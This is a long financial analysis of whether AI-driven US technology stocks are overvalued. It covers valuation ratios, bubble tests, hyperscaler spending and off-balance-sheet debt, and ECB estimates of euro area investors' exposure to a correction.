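| Inflation assumed | Real bond yield | Excess CAPE yield at a ratio of 40 |
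|---|---|---|
| 3.3%, roughly the past ten years' average | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 2.5% | 2.6% | −0.1% |
| 2%, the US central bank's target | 3.1% | −0.6% |

At a ratio of 37, each figure in the last column would be 0.2 percentage points higher. The same calculation gives about −1% for December 1999 and about 4% for late 2020. Shares are therefore a little less expensive relative to bonds than at the dot-com peak, but interest rates no longer help justify high share prices as they did in 2020.

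A low excess yield has not been a good timing signal either. In January 2021, Fortune (2021) described a scenario in which real bond yields rose to 3% and share prices halved. Real yields then rose substantially, but the S&P 500 nearly doubled.

The excess yield is also relevant to the theory with rational investors, in which prices fall because the risk premium rises. So far the excess yield has fallen instead. Either investors do not yet regard AI as a risk to the whole economy, or they expect enough profit growth, which the formula leaves out, to make up for that risk. If the real bond yield stayed at 1.8% and investors came to want an excess yield of 2% instead of 0.7%, the CAPE ratio would have to drop to about 26. Prices would then fall by 34% if average profits did not change.

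### The largest companies

The Magnificent Seven make up more than 35% of the S&P 500's value, according to 金融界. The index's ten largest companies accounted for about 38% of its value in early 2026 but only 31% of its profits. In 2000, the ten largest made up about 27% of its value.

The 2026 figures imply that the ten largest companies' price-earnings ratio was about 36% higher than that of the other 490 or so. If it fell to the others' level and profits did not change, the ten companies would lose 27% of their value. Even if no other share fell, the index would lose 10%, which is enough for a correction.

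The market leaders of 2000 were much more expensive than today's. The Daily Upside compares a forward ratio of about 35 for a fund that holds the Magnificent Seven with a ratio of 60 in 2000 for the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq companies. In a closer comparison in autumn 2025, Goldman Sachs put the typical Magnificent Seven company at 27 times forecast profits, about half the figure for the seven largest companies of the late 1990s.

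The companies of 2026 also have stronger profits. Dimensional's *US Market Not Partying Like It's 1999* reports that its measure of US companies' profitability rose from 42% to 62% in five years, whereas profitability fell in the five years after 1999. But this compares the years leading up to the current market with the years after 1999, and nobody knows yet how profitability will change over the next five years.

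Strong companies can be bad investments if buyers pay too much for their shares. Cisco, which makes network equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its yearly profits have roughly quadrupled since then, but its shares did not regain their 2000 peak until December 2025. The Magnificent Seven's shares are priced lower relative to profits than Cisco's were, so a fall as large as Cisco's is less likely. But if their price fell from 35 to 25 times profits and profits stayed the same, shareholders would still lose 29%.

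### Statistical tests for bubbles

Some economists look for bubbles in the path of prices alone. In an ordinary market, a share's past rise says little about its next move. In a bubble, each rise attracts more buyers, so prices grow faster and faster. The usual test fits this equation:

change in y = α + β × (previous y) + random error

Here y is normally the logarithm of the price. If β is zero, the price wanders at random. If β is clearly positive, growth speeds up as the price rises, and economists call the path explosive. They repeat the calculation over many periods, take the strongest result, and compare it with results from simulated prices that wander at random. They usually set the threshold so that the test wrongly labels only 5% or 10% of the simulated paths explosive.

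Peter Phillips of Yale helped invent the test. Basele, Phillips and Shi (2025), in *Speculative bubbles in the recent AI boom*, reported bubbles in the Nasdaq index and in every Magnificent Seven company except Apple between December 2022 and January 2025.

The true rate of false alarms may be far higher when a new technology is spreading. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets in which a technology raised dividend growth for a time and prices were always justified. At a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the test gave them in 93% of the simulations when applied to prices, and in all of them when applied to the ratio of prices to dividends. When investors correctly foresee faster growth, prices can accelerate just as they do in a mania.

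Chen and colleagues then estimated how much of the Nasdaq's rise could be explained by productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and tested the rest for explosive growth. They found none between 2020 and 2025. They also found none using the standard test without this adjustment, whereas Basele and colleagues did, so the result depends on the period and data chosen. Among the Magnificent Seven, only Tesla and Apple still showed explosive growth after a similar adjustment.

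That is less reassuring than it seems, because the method treats technology investment as a sign of real value. A 10% rise in such investment justifies a Nasdaq about 23% higher using the coefficients that Chen and colleagues estimated for 2006 to 2019, but only about 4% higher using those for 1975 to 1990. If overexcited investors are paying for too many data centres, the adjustment will hide part of the bubble, as the researchers acknowledge. Their adjusted test also only just detects the dot-com bubble, and misses it under several reasonable alternative settings.

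Large price swings also cause false alarms. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) designed a test that allows for changing volatility and applied it to 12 technology companies. For 2022 to 2026, an older version of the test detected bubbles in 11 of them, while the new test detected bubbles in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir and the chipmakers TSMC and Micron. They estimated that the bubbles in Alphabet, TSMC and Micron began in autumn 2025 and were still under way when their data ended in early 2026. They found no bubble in the Nasdaq index.

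Their threshold allows a 10% chance of a false alarm for each company. If the 12 companies were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 72%, but six false alarms would be very unlikely. However, technology shares move together, so the six results are not six separate pieces of evidence.

The tests identify periods of accelerating prices, so even a correct detection does not mean that a share is overpriced. Sarkar and Wells date the end of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but the company was worth far more in March 2026.

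The tests also can't cover some of the places where a bubble is most likely. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* argues that the danger is greatest in privately owned AI developers, companies that sell AI applications at thin profit margins, and speculative data-centre projects. Many of these have no daily share price to test, and Anthropic had been listed for only two weeks by early December.

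## Company accounts: AI spending, revenue and debt

Statistical tests on share prices cannot show whether AI is earning back what companies spend on it. Company accounts are better evidence, but Andersson and colleagues barely discuss them. By late 2026, revenue was multiplying at several AI businesses, but most of the large cloud companies could no longer pay for their data centres with cash from their operations.

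### Spending has outgrown cash flow

In *The AI split between US dollar and euro investment grade*, Karoui (2026), a strategist at the bond manager PIMCO, reports that the hyperscalers spent about $380 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in 2025. This spending should roughly double in 2026, and analysts expect it to exceed $1 trillion a year from 2027. Karoui thinks the build-out will overtake the telecoms boom of the late 1990s and become the largest investment cycle since the railways, adjusted for inflation.

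Alphabet spent about $91 billion in 2025. It plans to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026 and more than $300 billion in 2027, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet财报* (2026). Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 equalled 121% of operating cash flow, which is the cash that a company's ordinary business brings in. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure:

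$42.3 billion − $51.4 billion = −$9.1 billion

Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026 for the second quarter in a row, as 정 (2026) reports in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*, although 凤凰网 described it as the first time. In the second quarter it was −$5.9 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss* (2026). To meet its plan for the year, Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter. If its operations bring in the same amount of cash as in the third, free cash flow will be between −$21 billion and −$31 billion.

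Alphabet still made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years in which a company expects to use it. Chips that cost $60 billion and last six years reduce profit by $10 billion a year, although the company pays the full amount at once. If they last only three years, they should reduce profit by $20 billion a year. While spending is rising quickly, profits therefore look better than cash flow, which makes price-earnings ratios look better too.

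Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% on the day after the results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Cash flow was probably not the only reason, since revenue and profit also missed analysts' forecasts.

### Revenue, and Anthropic's third quarter

Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and sells AI chips, was the strong part of Alphabet's results. Its revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and its operating profit was $11.1 billion, or 36% of revenue. Some of that revenue comes from ordinary services such as data storage, but a doubling would be hard to explain without AI.

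Anthropic is a purer case, because nearly all its revenue comes from AI models. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, published by Fortune, reports the main figures from the company's securities filing. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, which implies revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.8 billion in the second quarter to about $5.4 billion in the third.

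The company made an operating loss of $567 million after an operating profit in the second quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing capacity. It spent about $1.03 for every dollar of revenue, which is unusually close to breaking even for a company growing this fast. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. These notes typically become more valuable as the company does, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it pays out no cash.

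Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying than its loss. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year. Spread evenly over ten years, for example, they would cost about $90 billion a year, before salaries and other expenses. Revenue would have to grow by about a third to cover that, and it grew by more than that in the third quarter alone. But such large commitments would make it hard for the company to cut its costs if growth stopped.

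### How much must a data centre earn?

Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centres. Chips and other computing equipment cost $60 billion, and the buildings, power supply and cooling, which last 20 years, cost $40 billion. The company needs a return of 8% a year, and electricity, staff and other running costs take 40 cents of each dollar of revenue. To recover a sum C over n years with a yearly return of r, it needs this much each year after running costs:

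C × r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n)

That comes to $4.1 billion a year for the buildings, plus $13.0 billion a year for the chips if they last six years or $23.3 billion if they last three. Since only 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after running costs, the company needs yearly revenue of $28 billion to cover these costs if the chips last six years, and $46 billion if they last three.

| Sum spent on data centres | Yearly revenue needed if chips last six years | Four years | Three years |
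|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $28 billion | $37 billion | $46 billion |
| $760 billion, about the 2026 forecast | $216 billion | $281 billion | $347 billion |
| $1 trillion, the forecast for 2027 | $284 billion | $370 billion | $456 billion |

Halving the life of the chips raises the required revenue by 60%. Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026) puts the life of AI hardware at four to six years, so the last column is pessimistic. Old chips often still work, but newer ones can do the same job with less electricity, which lowers the rent customers will pay for the old ones.

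Even if chips last six years, the spending of 2026 and 2027 together would require about $500 billion of revenue a year. Google Cloud's revenue is running at $123 billion a year and Anthropic's at $68 billion. Adding the two would count some money twice, because Anthropic pays Google for computing.

The example overstates the new revenue AI must bring in, because some of the spending supports search, advertising and older cloud services that already make money. But it also assumes that revenue starts at once, and each year of delay raises the required revenue by 8%. The hyperscalers need AI revenue to keep growing very fast for several years, though it does not have to reach $500 billion immediately.

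### Where the money comes from

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for most of their investment with their own cash. The shift to outside money was already visible in January 2026. That month Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, argued in *Financing the AI boom* that companies would have to borrow because they planned to invest so much. They judged the risks to financial stability to be moderate, provided that AI companies met high earnings expectations.

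Colliander (2026) reports in *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk* that capital expenditure has since overtaken operating cash flow at most hyperscalers. The companies sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the US market alone in 2026. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares in the third quarter, and its long-term debt was nearly six times as large as a year earlier.

Investors were eager at first, placing $125 billion of orders when Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, according to IESE Insight, a business school publication. In February 2026 Alphabet became the first technology company in decades to sell a 100-year bond. Analysts at BNP Paribas now expect hyperscalers to sell about $400 billion of bonds in 2027, and think the extra supply will end the long rally in corporate bonds, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*.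 A Barclays banker who helps to sell such bonds points out in Bautzer and Chavez-Dreyfuss's *Banks get creative and look further afield* that AI companies still account for only a small part of outstanding high-quality corporate debt.

AI companies also use private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other non-banks negotiate directly with borrowers. Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana uses private credit, with a separate company doing the borrowing. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that Blue Owl Capital, a private credit firm, owned 80% of the joint venture that built it. This kept the full debt off Meta's balance sheet. The bonds were rated A+, well above "junk", and yielded 6.58%.

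In deals of this kind, a hyperscaler signs a contract to use a data centre that somebody else will own. The owner borrows against the promised payments. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler does not have to record a lease as a liability until it starts using the building or equipment. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because, like a loan, they oblige a company to make future payments.

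These promises are now larger than the debt on the balance sheet. According to Shaping Tomorrow, the rating agency Moody's counted $969 billion of data-centre leases at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that had not yet begun. Counts that also include contracts to buy chips and other equipment are much higher. Alphabet alone listed $1.08 trillion of commitments in its third-quarter filing, some extending past 2031, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

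### Customers who fund one another

In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends all of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and owns a stake in the developer, and the developer gets its chips. Both companies seem to be growing, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

The deal turns out well if the developer uses the chips to earn money from outside customers. Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers for this reason. If those customers don't appear, the chipmaker loses future sales and the value of its stake at the same time.

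Circular deals also affect reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon own parts of Anthropic, and they record any rise in its value as "other income". Nvidia has stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Such stakes can also reduce profits, as in the third quarter, when losses on Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic cut its profit from $2.67 a share to $2.12. So investors who value Alphabet by its total profit are partly relying on the price of other AI companies' shares.

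### The ECB's analyses of AI debt

The November 2026 *Financial Stability Review* contains two short studies of AI borrowing. Puga and five ECB colleagues (2026) wrote the first, *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*. They estimate that eight companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic) had more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments in the second quarter of 2026, well above the liabilities on their balance sheets. A day earlier, the US Federal Reserve had counted more than $3 trillion at seven companies, using a different method.

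The companies will receive chips and computing capacity in return for the $4 trillion, and they may be able to renegotiate some contracts, so the sum is not equivalent to hidden debt. The total probably counts some spending twice. If Anthropic promises to rent capacity from a cloud company, and the cloud company promises to buy the chips for it, both promises can appear in the total. But a chain of promises is also fragile, because each company relies on the next to pay.

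The ECB economists write that the shift to debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". Subprime loans were mortgages to US borrowers with poor credit records, and losses on them set off the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Lichtenberg lists the similarities that the economists see:

- commitments that work like debt but do not appear as debt
- revenue that depends on the seller's own financing
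- credit ratings that may be too generous
- loans that outlast the assets they paid for
- borrowing that builds up outside the banks

Investors demand more interest from hyperscalers than from other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term bonds. This is only weak evidence that the rating agencies have made a mistake, because investors may want compensation for the large number of new bonds to come.

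The comparison with subprime mortgages also has limits. Most hyperscalers are highly profitable, whereas many subprime borrowers could never have afforded their loans. US private credit was $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024, or 4.7% of US GDP, compared with more than 10% for subprime mortgages in 2006, according to an ECB analysis in May reported in FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says*. But the private credit figure predates most of the recent AI borrowing and leaves out bonds.

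The second study, the ECB's *Big tech's growing presence in the euro-denominated bond market* (2026), covers the euro bonds sold by US hyperscalers. In August, some of the same economists had reported in *Big tech, big debt* (Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues, 2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had about €40 billion of euro bonds outstanding. These bonds made up only slightly more than 1% of the main euro corporate bond indices, but the five companies accounted for almost 10% of new euro bonds from non-financial companies. Amazon had made the largest sale in the market's history.

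Hyperscalers have a larger share of long-term bonds, and Colliander reports that they account for nearly 8% of high-quality euro bonds with more than ten years left to run. Pension funds and insurers like such bonds because they have to make payments far into the future. The ECB found early signs that these investors hold slightly more hyperscaler debt than the companies' share of the market would suggest. It also found that as hyperscalers' share of the market grows, interest rates on European corporate debt move more closely with US share prices, so European bonds protect investors less well against a fall in US shares.

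Lagarde (2026) wrote to two members of the European Parliament on 6 November that the hyperscalers' bond sales had affected similar corporate bonds only slightly and temporarily, and had not significantly affected the interest that governments pay. She added that euro area investors' exposure to AI debt "remains low for now" and that falling share prices would probably do more damage. The figures support her, since all the hyperscalers' euro bonds together are worth less than a tenth of the €440 billion that euro area households have in US technology shares.

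### How a fall in share prices reaches lenders

A fall in share prices does not directly cost lenders anything, since a company owes the same amount whatever its shares are worth. The losses reach them in stages:

1. Investors conclude that AI companies will earn less than they had hoped, and share prices fall. At this point only shareholders have lost money.
2. Companies that spend more than they earn still need new money. Selling shares raises less than before, and lenders ask for higher interest. Existing bonds, which pay the old rate, lose value. If the going rate rises from 4% to 5%, a three-year bond loses about 3% of its value and a 20-year bond about 12%.
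3. Weaker borrowers, such as young AI developers and small data-centre operators, run short of cash. They cancel orders, renegotiate leases or miss payments, and their suppliers lose revenue.
4. Some data centres lose their tenants. Suppose one cost $10 billion and its owners borrowed $8 billion of that. If it is now worth $6 billion, the owners lose their entire $2 billion and the lenders lose another $2 billion, a quarter of the loan.
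5. Lenders that have suffered losses lend less or sell other assets, and healthy companies find it harder to replace loans that fall due.

Hyperscalers can interrupt this sequence at the fourth stage. In some deals they guarantee part of the data centre's value, so they bear the first losses instead of the lenders. But the guarantee protects lenders only if the hyperscaler can pay, and a fall in AI revenue would weaken many hyperscalers at once. The ECB economists expect that, if earnings disappoint, the debt now outside the hyperscalers' balance sheets would gradually move onto those balance sheets and the companies' credit ratings would suffer.

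The short life of chips increases lenders' possible losses. Suppose a company borrows $6 billion to buy chips that lose their value evenly over five years, and repays the loan evenly over ten. After three years it still owes $4.2 billion, but the chips are worth only $2.4 billion. If the company fails then, selling the chips will not repay the lender in full.

Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual forum, is more optimistic about the lenders. Pension funds and insurers provide much of the money for AI, and they can wait out a bad market because their customers cannot all withdraw their savings overnight, as bank depositors can. Slok argues that a pension fund with a 20-year horizon is a suitable lender for a data centre that lasts 20 years. He is chief economist at Apollo, a large private credit firm, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he is right about the risk of a sudden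 run. His argument applies less to the risk of not getting repaid, because the chips will need replacing several times during those 20 years.

Banks also have some exposure to these deals because they provide credit lines to the companies that own the data centres, according to the BIS. Investors who bought AI assets with borrowed money are even more vulnerable. In July 2026 the US hedge fund Situational Awareness came close to collapse when leveraged bets on AI went wrong, and its assets shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion, according to Colliander.

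### Is the demand strong enough?

The case for optimism is that customers want more computing than the industry can supply. Google Cloud's revenue doubled while its profit margin stayed high, which would be unlikely if data centres stood empty. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term capacity, presumably because it could not get enough on better terms. Circular deals alone cannot easily explain such growth, since Alphabet says banks and other ordinary businesses are also buying more.

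AI developers are among the cloud companies' most important customers, and they rely partly on money from the cloud companies and chipmakers. A cloud company's revenue is secure only if the developers' own customers keep paying more. Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion is good evidence of real outside demand, but much weaker evidence that demand will grow quickly enough to pay for $895 billion of commitments.

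Investors are counting on that growth. Lagarde's letter cites analysts who expect earnings per share in the technology part of the S&P 500 to grow by around 45% a year over the next three to five years. At that rate, earnings per share would triple in three years and rise more than sixfold in five. Profit growth of 20% a year would be excellent for such large companies but still far below that forecast.

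Cheaper AI models are one way this could happen. Lagarde mentions price competition from an open-source model, which anyone can download and run. Price cuts are very damaging for a business with high fixed costs. In the break-even example, 60 cents of each dollar of revenue pays for the data centre and 40 cents covers running costs. If competition forces prices down by 30% and customers buy the same amount, revenue falls to 70 cents while running costs stay the same. That leaves 30 cents for the data centre, half as much as before. Lower prices may attract many more users, but in this example sales volume would have to double to make up for the cut.

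Free AI models would hurt AI developers more than data-centre owners. Companies that stopped paying Anthropic would still need chips to run a free model, and Google could rent them the computing power. Google would be worse off if the new models were cheap because they needed far fewer chips.

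## Holdings data: who in the euro area owns US technology shares

Lagarde expects falling share prices to hurt euro area investors more than AI debt because they own far more of the shares than of the debt. Andersson and colleagues put households' holdings of the shares at about €440 billion. Few savers could work out their own portion from an account statement, because it lists the funds they own but not the companies those funds invest in.

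### How the ECB traces shares to their owners

The ECB collects data on who holds each share and bond, and matches this data with a central database that describes every security. The resulting securities holdings statistics divide owners into groups such as households, insurers, pension funds and investment funds.

These statistics alone would make households look much safer than they are. A saver who puts €1,000 into a fund that follows the MSCI World appears as the owner of €1,000 of fund shares, while the fund appears as the owner of the shares in Nvidia and other companies. The look-through method links the two records by combining the holdings statistics with data on funds' investments and the financial accounts of each part of the economy (ECB, 2024). If Spanish households own a Luxembourg fund that buys German government bonds, the method shows that these households have indirectly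 lent money to the German government.

Suppose a group of funds has €20 billion in US technology shares. If households own 60% of the funds and insurers own 25%, the method assigns €12 billion of the shares to households and €5 billion to insurers. The remaining €3 billion belongs to the funds' other investors.

The result depends on how detailed the data are. Economists writing in the Central Bank of Ireland's *Behind the Data* received look-through data from the ECB that cover classes of assets, not the characteristics of individual securities, so they had to add each Irish fund's own list of securities to learn more about Irish households' investments. Andersson and colleagues must have used similarly detailed data to single out seven companies. Holdings data also leave out derivatives, so an insurer that has bought protection against a fall looks as exposed as one that has not.

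### What euro area investors own

Euro area investors own most of their Magnificent Seven shares through funds, including exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose own shares trade on a stock exchange. Andersson and colleagues give no amounts for insurers and pension funds in their text. Europa Press' *Los hogares de la eurozona arriesgan 440.000 millones en las 'Siete Magníficas'* (2026) reports about €250 billion for insurers and €200 billion for pension funds, consistent with Reuters' statement that the two together hold about as much as households.

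Europa Press and Reuters both tie the €440 billion to the Magnificent Seven, although the economists' wording is broader. The news agencies are probably right, because the economists refer readers to a chart headed "Euro area investors' Mag7 exposures". That part of the chart covers only indirect exposures, so any shares that households own directly would be additional.

| Investor | Exposure | Proportion of the investor's assets | Loss if the shares fall 30% | Loss if they fall 50% |
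|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households | €440 billion | 1.2 to 1.5% of financial wealth | €132 billion | €220 billion |
| Insurers | €250 billion | 4% of securities | €75 billion | €125 billion |
| Pension funds | €200 billion | 8% of securities | €60 billion | €100 billion |

The proportions for insurers and pension funds are based on totals of €5.9 trillion and €2.6 trillion from the May edition of the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026). Even a 50% fall would cost insurers only about 2% of their securities and pension funds about 4%. The typical European insurer also has more than twice the capital that regulators require. Households would bear part of the loss anyway, because many insurance policies and pension plans pay out whatever the underlying investments are worth.

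The figure for household wealth is less certain. *€37 trillion sitting idle* (Euronews, 2026) gives a total for European savings that may cover more than the euro area, so the table uses an assumed range of €30 trillion to €37 trillion. At either end of that range, US technology shares are a small part of what households own. Spread evenly over the roughly 350 million people in the euro area, €440 billion is about €1,250 each. Ownership is very uneven, though, and someone whose whole pension is in a world index fund has much more at stake than the average.

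The data are from the third quarter of 2025. The S&P 500 stood at about 6,690 at the end of that quarter and at 7,401 on 2 December 2026, so holdings that followed the index would have grown from €440 billion to about €490 billion. This estimate ignores new purchases and exchange rate changes. The ECB's May *Review* reports that funds, insurers and other non-banks almost stopped adding to their US shares in the second half of 2025.

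Baudino, Bosio and colleagues (2026) report in *Drivers of investor behaviour in highly valued equity markets* that euro area holdings of US shares quadrupled in the decade to 2025, while holdings of all shares doubled. They attribute about 70% of the increase in US shares to higher valuations and the rest to purchases. For every €100 of US shares held in 2015, investors therefore bought about €90 more and gained about €210 from rising prices. A 50% fall would cut the resulting €400 to €200, slightly more than the original holding plus the purchases. Long-standing investors would lose most of a decade's gains, while recent buyers would lose part of the savings they invested.

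The dollar's exchange rate could make these losses much larger or smaller. If US technology shares fell 30% and the dollar lost 10% against the euro, households would lose €163 billion rather than €132 billion. If the dollar gained 10% instead, they would lose €101 billion. The dollar's fall in 2025 cost euro area non-banks around €150 billion on their US shares, though rising share prices made up for it. The dollar rose after war broke out in the Middle East in 2026.

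### How much less would households spend?

People who lose wealth usually cut their annual spending by only a small part of the loss. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) compared US counties with different levels of stock ownership and estimated a cut of about 3 cents a year per dollar lost. *What Drives Personal Consumption?* (Slacalek, 2009) covered all kinds of wealth in 16 countries and found an eventual effect on spending of about 5 cents per dollar, but a much weaker effect in the euro area.

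| Fall in US technology shares | Household loss | Less spending at 1 cent per euro | At 3 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | €132 billion | €1.3 billion | €4 billion | €6.6 billion |
| 50% | €220 billion | €2.2 billion | €6.6 billion | €11 billion |

Euro area households spend roughly €8 trillion a year, so the largest figure in the table is only 0.14% of their spending. If households also bore all the losses of insurers and pension funds, and cut spending by 5 cents for each euro lost, a 50% fall would reduce their spending by about €22 billion, or just under 0.3%.

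The effect of share prices on spending depends on who owns the shares. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, 2020) found from Swedish records that the poorer half of households changed their spending by 23% of a gain or loss on shares, compared with about 3% for the richest 30%. Wealthier people own most fund shares, so 3 cents per euro gained or lost is a sensible central estimate for the euro area. This figure could grow as cheap ETFs attract people with smaller savings.

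The direct loss on US technology shares is therefore much too small to cause the "severe consequences" that Andersson and colleagues fear. For the damage to be severe, other assets would have to fall too, or companies would have to cut jobs and investment. The economists' argument about funds is one explanation of how the fall could spread to other assets.

### From losses to forced sales

Some links in the economists' chain, from losses to withdrawals to forced sales and further losses, are much stronger than others.

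Savers withdraw money after bad news, but usually gradually. The ECB estimates that a severe geopolitical shock leads investors to withdraw 3.6% of equity funds' assets and 4.3% of corporate bond funds' assets within six months. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, withdrawals from equity funds were mild by historical standards. Baudino and colleagues found that money in US technology funds reacts more strongly to economic news, interest rates and investors' appetite for risk than money in broad US or euro area equity funds.

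Funds now have less cash to meet withdrawals. Between early 2020 and early 2026, cash fell from 4% to about 2% of assets in equity funds, and from just under 6% to about 4% in bond funds. An equity fund with €980 million in shares and €20 million in cash would be worth €804 million if its shares fell by 20%. If savers then withdrew 5%, the fund would have to pay them about €40 million. Its cash would cover half of that, and it would have to sell shares for the rest. It would have to sell another €15 million of shares to bring its cash back to 2% of its assets.

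Such sales can push share prices below a reasonable level. Coval and Stafford (2007), in *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets*, studied US mutual funds from 1980 to 2004. Funds with large withdrawals reduced their existing holdings, and when several owned the same shares, the prices fell and later recovered. Investors who bought from them made unusually high returns. Wardlaw (2020), in *Measuring Mutual Fund Flow Pressure as Shock to Stock Returns*, showed that a popular measure of forced selling from later research partly contained the shares' own returns, and so exaggerated the effect on prices. Forced selling probably affects prices, but less than many studies suggested, and least for shares that many other investors are willing to buy.

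The last link, from lower prices to more withdrawals, is strongest in funds with assets that are hard to sell. A fund might hold €60 million in government bonds and €40 million in risky company bonds that would fetch only €30 million in a quick sale. If savers with €60 million leave first, the fund pays them in full by selling the government bonds. The remaining savers have €40 million on paper, but would get only 75 cents per euro if they all left too. Everyone therefore has a reason to leave early. In *Investor Flows and Fragility in Corporate Bond Funds*, Goldstein, Jiang and Ng (2017) found that savers left US corporate bond funds after poor returns more readily than they joined after good ones, especially when the bonds were hard to sell. In equity funds, savers respond more strongly to good returns than to poor ones.

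### March 2020

The best recent test was in early 2020, when the pandemic began and the S&P 500 fell 34% in less than five weeks. The most dangerous fund withdrawals, however, were from bond funds. Falato, Goldstein and Hortaçsu (2021), in *Financial Fragility in the COVID-19 Crisis*, found that savers withdrew about a tenth of the average US corporate bond fund's assets in February and March 2020. Withdrawals were heaviest from funds with hard-to-sell bonds, and reversed after the US Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate bonds.

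The funds first sold the assets that were easiest to sell, as Andersson and colleagues expect. Ma, Xiao and Zeng (2022), in *Mutual Fund Liquidity Transformation and Reverse Flight to Liquidity*, link these sales to unusual pressure on US government bonds and high-quality corporate bonds. So many funds sold safe assets at once that the trouble affected those assets as well as risky ones.

The IMF's *Growth of Nonbanks is Revealing New Financial Stability Risks* (2025) estimates that if savers withdrew money from US mutual funds as they did in March 2020 and interest rates rose by 0.8 percentage points, the funds would have to sell nearly $200 billion of bonds. About three-quarters would be US government bonds, equal to roughly half a percent of the government bond market. The market could absorb those sales on a normal day but might have difficulty if hedge funds and foreign investors were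 also selling.

The events of March 2020 support the economists' description of how fund sales spread, but they are an imperfect guide to an AI correction. Companies and households suddenly needed cash then because the economy was shutting down, which is a much stronger reason to withdraw money from a bond fund than a loss on Nvidia shares.

### Which funds are vulnerable?

The funds that hold most of the Magnificent Seven are among the least likely to get into trouble. Investors trade many tens of billions of dollars of these seven companies' shares on an ordinary day. If euro area households withdrew 5% of their €440 billion over a month, funds would have to sell about €1 billion a day, which by itself would hardly affect prices. Households, insurers and pension funds in the euro area together own only about 5% of the seven companies, which were worth roughly $20 trillion when the ECB collected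 the data. A spiral in these shares would need heavy selling by investors elsewhere.

ETFs weaken the chain further. A saver who wants to leave sells ETF shares to another investor on the exchange, without involving the fund. If there are too few buyers, the ETF's price falls below the value of the shares it owns. Specialised dealers then buy ETF shares, exchange them with the fund for the underlying company shares and sell those. This still puts selling pressure on Nvidia or Apple shares, but the fund does not need cash, and the remaining savers do not bear the cost of the withdrawals. Some European ETFs pay dealers in cash instead and must sell shares to raise it, though they usually charge the dealer for the cost.

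These points answer much of the argument about forced sales of US technology shares, but they do not rule out a steep fall. If savers all want to sell, they can push prices down even when no fund is in distress. ETFs also make selling quick and easy, which may matter more if many of their owners have never lived through a long fall.

The more vulnerable funds own other things:

- High-yield bond funds lend to companies with weak credit ratings. During the tariff turmoil of April 2025, withdrawals exceeded these funds' average cash holdings, so some probably had to sell bonds.
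- Some private credit funds let savers withdraw money although the loans are very hard to sell. In the euro area, 79% of private credit funds do not allow withdrawals before a fixed date. In the United States, withdrawal requests in early 2026 often exceeded the limits that funds set on them, and many of these funds had lent to software companies that AI might harm.
- Hedge funds borrow to increase their bets. Those that trade on small price differences between similar bonds have about €25 of assets for every €1 of their own money, so a 4% loss would wipe them out. They own few technology shares but would suffer if the turmoil reached government bonds.

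An AI correction could affect these funds if savers became more cautious in general, or if AI borrowers ran into financial trouble. That is plausible, but it involves more steps than the scenario in the August post, where the same fund loses money on technology shares and is forced to sell assets. A fund that holds both US shares and corporate bonds comes closest to the economists' description.

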